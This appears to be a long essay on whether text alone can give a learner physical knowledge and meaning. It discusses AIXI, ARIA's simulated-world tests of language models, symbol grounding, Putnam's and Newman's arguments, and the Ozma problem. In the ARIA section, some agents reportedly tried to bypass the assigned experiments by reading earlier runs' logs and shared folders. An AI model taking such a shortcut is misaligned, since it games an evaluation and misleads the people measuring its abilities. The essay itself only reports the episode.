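These priors are deliberately perverse, and nobody has shown that a sensible choice of machine would lead to one. But "sensible" has no satisfactory definition here, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence.

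The obvious fix is to make the agent explore more than its prior would lead it to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Such an agent would eventually ask about the needle. But Leike and Hutter say that BayesExp, another agent designed to explore, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous.

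### A learner outside the world

Another objection is that AIXI misunderstands its own place in the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because the theory puts them outside their environment and lets them interact with it only in set ways. Hutter accepts this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote with Wyeth, compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

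Critics argue that such an agent could never learn that it can die. Each program it considers takes in actions and returns percepts. None of these programs can contain a computer that carries out AIXI's own reasoning, because no program can compute what AIXI does. If AIXI controlled a robot, it might drop an anvil on the robot's head to see what happened next. The critics don't think including programs that stop would help much, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits and nothing in AIXI's past would favour the programs that contain one.

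An anonymous AIXI specialist replied that there is no real difference between receiving no more percepts and receiving a blank screen with the worst possible reward forever. AIXI gives some weight to every computable future, including that one. It might not know in advance that anvils are dangerous, but the same is true of a child, and people could teach it by giving low rewards when it took smaller risks. The specialist also thought AIXI could cope with damage. If a blow to the robot made the command for the left arm move the right arm, AIXI would be in another computable environment.

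The specialist seems to be right about death. Leike and Hutter's definitions let an environment stop producing percepts, which one can interpret as the agent's death, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to assign values to histories that end. Text would also help, since a library describes what anvils do to computers. AIXI could learn that percepts and reward stop after a certain computer breaks, and that may be all it needs to protect the computer. But even if it knew the physics of that computer in full, it would have no hypothesis on which its own reasoning takes place inside it.

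Several theorists have tried to make the agent part of the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter think well of a version that uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. This lets the agent form hypotheses about itself. They also study a simpler version, joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as more data to predict. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, joint AIXI can fail to learn an environment in which the reward equals the action. It is an open question whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

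### Language models in invented worlds

Nobody can run AIXI, but language models can already order experiments and read the results. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, tested this. ARIA built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had around five hidden rules, unlike anything on Earth, so that a model couldn't recall them from its training text.

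A program called Albert gives a language model different jobs in turn. As the Explorer, the model makes some first observations with the world's three to six simulated instruments. The Theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, the Director picks one to test, and the Technician runs the test. If the records get too long, the Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

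| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all but one rule | all rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

Each of the last three worlds had rules that no model found. ARIA also saw a large improvement over the models from the previous six months.

The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. Other language models counted the correct rules, and people checked many of the results. ARIA did not penalize wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting a long list of guesses, although guesses based on ordinary science would rarely match such strange rules. The results are good evidence that models can find some unfamiliar rules by experiment. They don't show how much the experimenting contributed, because ARIA describes no comparison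 with a model that only read a fixed set of results. The instruments gave readings directly from the simulated world, so using them was closer to sensory access than to reading what people had written.

In Alloy, ARIA's second test, the model had to mix 40 base compounds, which interacted in unexpected ways, into the best material it could, and it lost points for every attempt. Like AIXI, it had to choose between finding out more and using what it knew. ARIA ran each of four models 50 times in each of several setups. Letting the models write their own programs, or keep notes on strategy from earlier runs, helped surprisingly little. Some programs helped with the search, but others led to long bouts of debugging.

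In early runs, some agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to avoid the experiments by looking up previous attempts instead of working out the rules again. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another, since the test was meant to measure discovery. It also remarked that the agents weren't being irrational, because old logs are useful evidence. AIXI would probably have looked too, if opening a log took one turn and repeating the experiments took hundreds.

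## Whether the meanings of words can be learned from text

A learner that reads "the stone fell" learns about stones only if the word "stone" means something to it. Researchers disagree about whether text alone could give it that meaning, and much of the disagreement is about what "meaning" is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

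### A dictionary in an unknown language

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word she looks up leads only to more Chinese words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) mentions. He used the case in 1990 to introduce the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how the symbols in a machine could have what *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls "intrinsic meaning", which doesn't depend on people interpreting them.

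An adult might still manage to learn Chinese from the dictionary, as people who decipher dead languages do, because she already has a language and knows the world that the dictionary describes. Someone who had to learn Chinese this way as a first language would look up each word and find only other words she didn't understand, and would never learn what any of them meant. A text-only learner is in the same position as the first-language learner.

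The argument needs the premise that symbols can't all get their meanings from other symbols. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Harnad held that some symbols must get their meanings from their relation to the world outside the system. Otherwise the symbols mean something only to us, as the words in a book do.

Harnad requires only some symbols to be grounded in perception. A child who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. Most people learn most of their physics second-hand like this, so Harnad's premise allows someone to learn a great deal from text once she has a few grounded words, but a text-only learner has none to start from.

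Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped to solve the problem by combining them with neural networks that would connect the symbols to what a machine senses. The network in a text-only language model receives only tokens, so it doesn't supply that connection.

### The octopus and the library

The best-known recent version of the argument is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, but it never sees the islands. Eventually it can predict one person's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from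 some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller conclude in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (the marks themselves) cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate. The training text contains only the form, but their conclusion also requires the premise that a learner can't infer the speaker's intent from it. This is a strong premise, since people often infer causes they can't observe from the traces those causes leave.

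The bear example does little to support it. The octopus fails mainly because it has overheard so little, and the two people it listened to had never discussed bears. A library describes how bears behave and how people make weapons out of sticks, and current language models give sensible answers to questions about both. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, retell the story with a harder test, in which the octopus must determine which object is a coconut. Hearing more about bears would obviously help the octopus give advice about them, because that takes structural knowledge, but it is much less obvious that hearing more about coconuts would help it pick one out if it doesn't know what any other word refers to either.

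Bender later described a person in a similar position. She asked readers who know no Thai whether they could learn to understand it if they had unlimited time in Thailand's national library, but someone had removed every book that contained pictures or another language.

They could probably learn some of it. They would soon work out the digits and their order from the page numbers, and this would let them read tables. A reader who came across the free-fall table might recognise the total distance a stone has fallen after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and guess that the words above the numbers meant "time" and "distance". But she would be using what she already knew about falling.

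The library argument depends on the premise that the reader starts with no knowledge of the world. With that premise, it is fairly convincing about reference. It is less convincing about structural knowledge, because our feeling that we would learn nothing may only reflect how bad we are at tracking which words occur together in millions of books.

### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill defend *conceptual role theory*, which says that a concept's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. They reject the idea that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. We understand "justice", although nobody can point to it, and "perpetual motion machine", although none could exist.

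They think the same holds for many words that do name objects. We could imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. Their common feature is roughly that someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. A learner can find out from text how stamps, payment, letters and delivery are connected.

Their example from physics is *f* = *ma*, or force equals mass times acceleration. The equation doesn't exactly define any of the three terms, but it relates them to each other. Most people can't explain what mass ultimately is, yet they can work out that a force of 10 newtons gives a 2-kilogram stone an acceleration of 5 metres per second per second. A text-only learner can do this too. If the meaning of "force" consists largely of such relations, the learner has much of that meaning.

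Text contains clues to these roles because people's concepts helped to produce it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several changing quantities from a record of just one. For instance, a pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, but positions recorded at short intervals are enough to recover both, because the differences between them give the velocity. Nobody has shown that text meets the conditions for such a reconstruction, so the comparison supports only the conclusion that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can't recover.

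Piantadosi and Hill also say that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. This isn't quite fair, since Bender and Koller define meaning by what speakers intend. Piantadosi and Hill discuss intention separately, arguing that a model has something like intention if its words express its internal representations, and that models probably also do some implicit planning.

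According to conceptual role theory, a learner can gain a good deal of structural knowledge from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. In their view, the octopus therefore lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. Before chemists discovered that water is H2O, people also lacked part of the meaning of "water", but the word wasn't meaningless to them.

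Learning a word's meaning from its relations to other words works better for "justice" than for "stone". It seems that a learner could know everything people say about how stones, forces and distances are related and still have a consistent system that isn't about anything. Hilary Putnam went further and argued that no such system can determine what its own words refer to. Anyone who says that the learner knows about stones needs some other account of how its words are connected to them.

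### Meaning inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) offer such an account in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, which starts with two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, since Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved this.

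Suppose Luke has read nothing about Peano except one article consisting of that sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel and not of Peano. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, his message would be about Gödel and would be true. But it is false, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. It does so because the name reached Luke through a chain of people that leads back to Peano.

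This view is externalism applied to words instead of thoughts. Putnam, one of its founders, observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, because she uses "beech" for whatever the experts call a beech.

A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's words could therefore refer to things it has never encountered, provided that it belongs to the community that uses those words, though they don't claim to have shown that it does. One might require a speaker to draw the usual inferences from a word, which models should be able to learn because those inferences connect words to other words. One might also require a speaker to intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as her community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have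 such an intention, and warn against demanding more of models than we demand of children.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange messages, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that his words refer to things outside the chamber. Izzy learns almost entirely from text, but he also has a human brain, and we may be willing to count him as one of us for that reason. His case therefore doesn't settle whether a language model's words refer to things in the world.

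Reference of this kind doesn't require the speaker to know much. Luke can refer to Peano even though he couldn't recognize him in a photograph. Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers who have only language, one on Earth and one on a planet where a different substance fills the role of water. When they write "water", they refer to different liquids. Since they are internally identical, neither could tell from its own thoughts which liquid it was writing about.

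On the community view, then, a text-only learner's words can be linked to things even if the learner could not recognise those things. The link matters for physical knowledge because, if "stone" in the learner's sentences refers to stones, its claim that a stone falls four times as far in twice the time is about stones and is not just a pattern of symbols. But the learner cannot work out what red looks like from the role of the word "red" or from its history.

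### Learning a language from assertions

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what computer programs do by reading their source code, without seeing one run. One reply was that code contains clues, because programmers write tests and usually assert things that are true. For example, one line of a test might set x to 3 and the next assert that x equals 3.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could get from an unlimited supply of such clues. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, meaning the text around them, and it always gets the right answer. It uses these answers to give each expression a code. A second program, which can't ask questions, then receives the codes of two expressions and a context, and must decide whether the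 expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is right every time, in every language the learner might have faced, the learner has *emulated* the meanings.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In a language of simple sums, for example, "2+6" is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at the first one that does, which is "8", and uses that string's position in the order as the code for "2+6". "5+3" gets the same code, and "5+4" gets a different one. The search always ends, because the learner will reach "2+6" itself if it finds nothing earlier.

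Even this success gives only structural knowledge. The codes show which expressions have the same value, but not that the value of "2+6" is the number of legs on a spider.

#### A hidden number

In most programming languages, the value of an expression can depend on its context. Merrill and colleagues give an example in which this makes emulation impossible. Each program contains a particular number *n* and checks whether it is less than *M* (unrelated to Solomonoff's universal prior). *M* is the same in every program of the language and could be any whole number or infinity, but the learner isn't told its value. The learner can choose any *n* and ask whether the result of the check equals True.

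Suppose it tries 10, then 1,000, then 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time.

| *n* | Result if *M* is infinite | Result if *M* is 1,000,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,000,000 | True | True |
| 1,000,001 | True | False |

The answers so far fit both columns. The learner could ask about 1,000,001 as well, but then *M* might be 1,000,002.

The general proof starts with the case in which *M* is infinite. The learner must stop making queries at some point, or it will never produce a code. Let *q* be the largest *n* in its queries. If *M* had been *q* + 1, all the answers would have been the same, so the learner would have produced the same codes. The program that uses the codes must then determine whether the check gives True when *n* is *q* + 1. The correct output is yes if *M* is infinite and no if *M* is *q* + 1. The program has the same information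 in both cases, so it gives the same output and is wrong in one of them.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The difficulty arises only because *M* may be infinite. A learner that knew *M* was finite could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer changed. If no program contained an *n* above a million, the learner would need only about 20 questions, because each one can halve the range of possible values.

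The theorem also relies on a definition that allows no mistakes, as Merrill and colleagues point out, whereas we might say that a person understands a language even if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a learner sees the values of *n* in order and always expects the next answer to be the same as the last. After the first answer, it will make at most one mistake, however many programs it sees. Solomonoff induction would also make only a limited number of mistakes here.

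Sensory access wouldn't remove the problem either. Someone who drops stones from higher and higher towers can't prove that the same law holds at every height, because it might change just above the tallest tower she has tried. The theorem is about what follows from a finite number of answers, and a camera also supplies only a finite number of observations.

Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages. They expect a similar result to hold for them, though, because English is more complicated than their example and many of its words depend on what is happening in the world. But a more complicated language can also offer more kinds of clues. For instance, a manual could include the sentence "*M* is infinite", and a learner that had worked out what "infinite" meant from other text would know something it could not learn from any finite number of queries.

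### Reading entailment off probabilities

A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) published a more positive result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They proved that one can work out which sentences entail which from a perfect language model's probabilities, if the writers of its text follow certain norms. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

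The argument begins with writers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. A writer who has just written "I have two cats" also believes "I have a cat", so she is as likely to write that next as to repeat "I have two cats". "I have a black cat" is less likely on average, because not everyone who has two cats has a black one.

Real writers try to be informative, so the main theorem is about writers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of writing it. After "I have two cats", the sentence "I have a cat" adds no information, and only the effort affects how likely it is. The same is true when someone writes "I have a cat" twice in a row. So *x* entails *y* exactly when

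p(*x*, *y*) / p(*x*, end) = p(*y*, *y*) / p(*y*, end).

Here p(*x*, *y*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* and then *y*, and p(*x*, end) is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. Each side compares adding *y* with stopping.

Suppose that after "I have two cats", people stop 10% of the time, add "I have a cat" 0.01% of the time, and add "One is orange" 1% of the time. They then add "I have a cat" a thousandth as often as they stop, and "One is orange" a tenth as often. Suppose also that people repeat either of these added sentences a thousandth as often as they stop after it. For "I have a cat", the two ratios are equal, so "I have two cats" entails it. For "One is orange", they differ by a factor of 100.

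The result may apply to physics as well as to the logic of words, because only situations that writers might believe in count. If no writer thinks that a stone released in a kitchen might hang in mid-air, then by the equation's test, releasing it there entails that it falls. A learner could find physical regularities this way, along with any false ones that every writer believes.

#### From the ideal model to real ones

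The theorem assumes that the model has exactly the right probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner that only counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train its 2020 model GPT-3, to apply the test to four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to apply it to ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also uses the probability that someone immediately repeats a sentence. Such repetition is so rare that a model could estimate its probability very badly with almost no effect on the model's average penalty.

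Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 (all old by 2026), using sentence pairs that people had labelled. They also report that the theorem needs correcting, because a sentence that nearly contradicts the one before it can pass the test too. On the general collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished pairs with entailment from pairs without it better than chance, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text usually did better.

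According to the theory, a sentence that adds nothing new should be unlikely to come next. However, the models gave higher scores to sentences that followed logically from the previous one, so the test worked in reverse. The original direction worked better in some special cases, such as sentences whose logic depends on "and" and "or".

Merrill and colleagues suspect that people are more redundant than the theory assumes. In books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. They estimate that writers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. Some writers repeated themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complained of a lemon in his beer and added that it was not an orange. Others were summing up or drawing a conclusion. Allowing for readers who miss a sentence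 didn't explain the reversal. Assuming that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in might help, but this doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The models may also have misjudged the probabilities.

The experiment is good evidence that the models' probabilities contain information about entailment. But the researchers needed human labels to discover whether higher or lower scores indicated entailment. A text-only learner wouldn't have those labels, though it could look for passages in which writers say that one thing follows from another.

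## What no description can settle

If nobody wrote down how far a glass fell before it broke, a reader can't work out the height, but one more sentence would supply it. The ship's log left open whether the barometer's needle caused storms, and a few entries about days when a sailor pushed the needle would have settled the question. Both are cases of *underdetermination*, in which two or more accounts of the world fit all the available data equally well, and more data would resolve both.

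Suppose a learner has every true sentence anyone could write and understands them as well as a reader can. Some questions would arguably remain unanswered.

### A map from a table of distances

Suppose a book gives the distances between four towns in leagues but never explains how long a league is.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
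| D | 12 | 15 | 13 | 0 |

A reader can turn this into a map with a ruler and compasses. She puts B anywhere on the paper and C 14 units away in any direction. A is 9 from B and 5 from C, and these distances add up to 14, so A lies on the straight line between them. D is 15 from B and 13 from C, so it lies where a circle of radius 15 around B crosses one of radius 13 around C.

The map shows things that aren't listed in the table. Since 9² + 12² = 15², the road from A to D meets the line between B and C at a right angle. If the ground is flat, the distance of 12 between A and D follows from the other five distances, so the reader can test whether the ground is flat.

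But she had to make four choices that the table didn't settle. She chose where to put B, which direction to put C in, and how long to draw a league. She also had to choose between two places for D, because the circles cross once on each side of the line. The two possible maps are mirror images with the same distances.

The book could add that B is on the coast and C is due north of B. This would relate the towns to the coast and the pole, but the reader could still move, turn, flip or stretch the map that includes them all. Someone who stood in B, looked towards C and D and then walked to C would settle all four choices.

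When a map covers the whole universe, nothing lies outside it, so it is doubtful that its position and direction are facts anyone is missing. It is harder to say this about its handedness and scale.

### Telling a Martian which side is left

In *The Ozma Problem and the Fall of Parity*, Martin Gardner (1991) asks how we could explain left and right to the inhabitants of another planet if there were no object that both we and they could see. He called this the Ozma problem, after a project that listened for radio signals from other stars.

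The physicist Richard Feynman gave students at Cornell a version of the problem in 1964, according to Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II*. A friendly Martian asks over the telephone what we look like inside, and we tell him that the heart is on the left. He asks which side that is. We could tell him that a solution of beet sugar rotates polarised light in a particular direction, but he has no beets to test. Sugar molecules come in two mirror-image forms, and living things on Earth make only one. Living things on his planet might, by accident, make the other. Proteins and DNA wouldn't help either, for the same reason.

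Other definitions fail in the same way. We could tell the Martian that the hands of a clock move to the right at the top of the dial, or that someone facing north has west on her left. If he had left and right reversed, he would picture our clocks and our planet reversed too, and his picture would still be consistent. Sending him a photograph dot by dot wouldn't help, because he would need to know which side each row starts on.

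Until 1956, physicists believed that experiments couldn't help either, because every known law seemed to hold equally well in a mirror. That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked this for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues checked it the following winter. They cooled radioactive cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up its spinning nuclei, and counted the electrons the nuclei emitted as they decayed.

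Suppose a current in an upright coil of wire produces the field, and the electrons leave along the coil's axis. A mirror beside the coil, parallel to the axis, reverses the direction of the current but not the direction in which the electrons leave. If the laws were the same in the mirror, the electrons would have to favour the same end whichever way the current ran. But turning the apparatus upside down reverses the current and swaps the ends, so the favoured end would have to change with the current. Both can be true only if equal numbers leave in each direction. Wu's team found unequal numbers, so the laws are not the same in the mirror.

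We can now give the Martian instructions. He should put cold cobalt-60 in an upright coil, run a current through the wire, and stand at the end where more of the decay electrons come towards him. At the top of the coil, the electrons in the wire are moving to his left. He can learn "top" from gravity and "towards" from his own body, and the instructions don't mention left or right until the end.

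It would give him the wrong answer if he were made of antimatter, but he could first check for this using small differences in particle decays, which experiments have found since the 1960s.

The recipe works because the weak force is the same on both planets, but the Martian has to carry it out. A text-only learner can memorise every step and still have nothing to apply the recipe to. Suppose engineers connect it to two robot arms by two unlabelled wires. It can't work out from its library which wire runs to the left arm. The missing information is a single bit, which the engineers could supply by telling it "the first wire", but only because they and the learner can now refer to the same wires.

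Sight alone doesn't remove the limit. A Martian who can see but has no cobalt and nothing else in common with us faces the same limit as the text-only learner.

### Atoms as rulers

Feynman thought that telling the Martian our size would be easy, because hydrogen atoms are the same size everywhere. Someone 1.7 metres tall is about 16 billion hydrogen atoms tall.

This works because it gives a length as a ratio, and ratios don't depend on units. Physics contains several *dimensionless constants*, numbers with no unit attached, which a text can state completely. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, whatever unit is used. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electric force between particles, is about 1/137 in any consistent system of units.

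A metre is different. For decades the official metre was the length of a metal bar near Paris, and a reader who couldn't get to Paris could know that the bar was one metre long without knowing how long that was. Now a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and a second is the time taken by 9,192,631,770 cycles of the microwaves that correspond to a particular transition in caesium atoms. A metre is therefore about 30.66 wavelengths of those microwaves, which anyone with caesium and the right equipment can measure.

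If the book about the four towns had given the length of a league in metres, the text-only learner could have expressed every distance in these wavelengths and compared the distances with the heights of people and the sizes of atoms. It is hard to say what fact about size it would still lack, apart from which things the words "caesium" and "hydrogen" name. People with senses may be no better off. If every length doubled overnight, including the sizes of atoms and the distance light covers between two ticks of an atomic clock, no measurement would reveal it, and arguably nothing would have changed.

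### How little pure structure says

One might try to explain which thing "caesium" names by adding more description. Caesium is the element whose atoms have 55 protons, a proton is a particle 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and so on. If every word could be explained this way, the learner would need only structure.

Bertrand Russell thought that everyone's knowledge of the physical world was like this. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that we perceive only matter's effects on us. If two notes differ in pitch, we can infer that their causes differ in some corresponding way, but not what those causes are like in themselves. He concluded that we know only the structure of the world outside our perceptions.

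The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928). He begins by explaining that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members one to one, so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

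On Russell's view, we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure. Newman objects that this is true of any collection with the right number of members.

Suppose a world contains only a stone, a bottle and a cup. We can describe what happened there in more and more structural terms.

| Claim | Could it be false in a world of three things? |
|---|---|
| The stone hit the bottle, the bottle hit the cup, and there were no other hits | Yes, if the stone missed |
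| One thing hit another, which hit the third, and there were no other hits | Yes, if there was only one hit |
| Some relation holds from one thing to another, from that one to the third, and in no other case | No |

The last claim can't be false because, in logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation. Even if the three things had never touched, we could list the pairs "stone, bottle" and "bottle, cup", and being on this list would be a relation with the right structure. We could also list pairs that relate each thing to both of the others. We therefore learn only how many things there are from the claim.

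Newman anticipated that a defender of Russell might refuse to count a mere list as a real relation. In his example, four objects are named *a*, α, β and γ, and the relation is having names from different alphabets, which is more than a list. In the world of three things, the relation can be alphabetical order, since "bottle" comes just before "cup" and "cup" just before "stone". These relations are trivial, but to exclude them we would have to know something about a relation besides its structure, and Russell had said that we know nothing else.

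Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, print the letter in which Russell conceded to Newman. Russell wrote that Newman's article had made it obvious that his own statements were "either false or trivial", but that he had never really meant that we know only structure. He said he had always assumed that physical events could be next to our perceptions in space and time, and that we can perceive this relation. Newman thought that Russell needed a directly known relation of this kind, but that defending the revised theory would take much more argument.

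Demopoulos and Friedman also point out that, on Russell's original view, the rest of a theory is automatically true if the theory is consistent and gets every observation right, as long as the world contains the right number of things. For a learner that observes only text, any consistent theory of falling stones would then be true if it predicted that text correctly. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that the view is wrong, because we find out from evidence whether matter consists of atoms.

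Knowing how things are related is therefore valuable only if the learner understands some of the relations. A learner that understands "farther" and "later" learns something substantial when it reads that a stone falls farther in the later seconds, even if it doesn't know which things are stones. If it knows "farther" and "later" only as positions in a pattern of words too, it learns very little. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks all words get their meaning entirely from other words.

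People can learn what "farther" and "later" mean from perception, though Newman's objection still applies to any purely structural claims about electrons. A text-only learner has less to start from. It receives its symbols in order and can tell whether two are the same, so it might grasp "next", "same" and the counting numbers directly. That may be enough to escape the objection, but being next in a sentence is very different from being next to something in space.

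### Making "stone" mean the bottle

Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against the idea that even a perfect theory might be false. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) imagines a consistent, simple and elegant theory that predicts every observation correctly. He assumes that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory implies this. By a theorem of logic, the theory is true of some abstract collection with exactly as many members as the world has. We can pair each member with a different thing in the world, and let each word stand for the things paired with what it stood for in the collection. The theory is then true of the world, so Putnam asks what it could mean to say that it might really be false.

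A simpler version reassigns our words among the things we already talk about. In the example in PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, "cat" might end up applying to cherries. We can do the same with the stone, the bottle and the cup, supposing that only the stone is heavy.

| Word | Usual meaning | Reshuffled meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "stone" | the stone | the bottle |
| "bottle" | the bottle | the cup |
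| "cup" | the cup | the stone |
| "heavy" | applies to the stone | applies to the bottle |

"The stone is heavy" is true on both readings, because on the second it means that the bottle is among the things "heavy" now applies to. "The cup is heavy" is false on both. If we reshuffle "hit" and every other word to match, no sentence changes from true to false or the reverse. An unlimited number of true sentences would therefore fit both readings equally well.

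Putnam's argument applies to everyone, including people who can see. "There is a cow in front of me" stays true under his reinterpretation whenever there seems to be a cow, so looking at the cow doesn't settle what "cow" refers to. He also denies that we can settle it by saying that "cow" refers to whatever causes us to use the word, because what "causes" refers to is just as puzzling.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, finds Putnam's conclusion incredible and looks for the mistake. In his example, a detective decides to call whoever committed certain murders "Jack the Ripper". This description can fix what the name refers to because the detective's other words already refer to things. Putnam's argument shows that if we tried to introduce every word this way at once, there would be far too many ways to make the whole theory true, so something besides its truth must limit what the words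 refer to.

Lewis suggests that the world limits how a language can be interpreted, because some things and classes are more natural than others. Mass and electric charge are among the most natural properties, and cats and pencils are somewhat less natural. An object consisting of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is far less natural. On his view, the right interpretation of a language best balances making its speakers' theory true with giving their words natural referents. In a larger world, a reshuffled "heavy" would apply to a jumble of things with nothing in common except that their partners in the shuffle are heavy, so the usual meaning would be the better interpretation.

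Putnam would answer that Lewis's requirement adds more sentences to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "natural" along with everything else. Lewis replies that this confuses two requirements. He requires that our words actually refer to natural things, not that the sentence "our words refer to natural things" come out true on some interpretation. Someone who keeps asking what "natural" refers to can't lose the debate, but Lewis points out that the other side may still be right.

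This reply seems correct, though it doesn't prove that naturalness is the limit we need. If Lewis is right about naturalness, a text-only learner with a rich and mostly true theory could refer to mass and charge in much the same way as people do, because how natural a property is doesn't depend on whether anyone has seen it.

### Links that run through the writers

Naturalness can't choose between duplicates, however. Suppose a distant planet is an exact copy of ours, with four towns at the same distances. The table of distances is true of both sets of towns, and both are equally natural. What makes it a table of our towns is that someone measured them and wrote down the results. A causal link of this kind exists whether or not anyone describes it, so Lewis's reply to Putnam can protect it as well. (Lewis himself thought that causal theories of reference often work but sometimes fail.)

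A text-only learner arguably has indirect links to physical things through the people who wrote its text, whether or not it can discover those links. Most people's links to Neptune are also indirect.

Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model's text comes from many communities, so some of its words may not have a definite reference, though they think people have the same problem on a smaller scale. They also distinguish the question of whether a model's words refer to anything from the question of whether the model itself does, and they don't try to answer the second.

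Links of this kind wouldn't solve the Martian's problem. If he picked up the word "left" from our broadcasts, it would refer to left when he used it, but he still couldn't raise his left hand when we asked him to.

### What Mary learns when she sees red

Frank Jackson introduced Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, in 1982 to argue that some facts aren't physical. Mary has no trouble with reference or handedness, and in the room she learns, among other things, exactly what people's brains do, and what people say, when they see something red. When someone finally shows her a ripe tomato, she still seems to learn something. If she already knew all the physical facts and has now learned a new fact, that fact isn't physical.

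Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it by looking, and doesn't learn a fact. On this account, her books left out no fact about red, just as cycling manuals don't leave out a fact that only cyclists know. The books failed to teach her what red is like because reading is a poor way to acquire these abilities.

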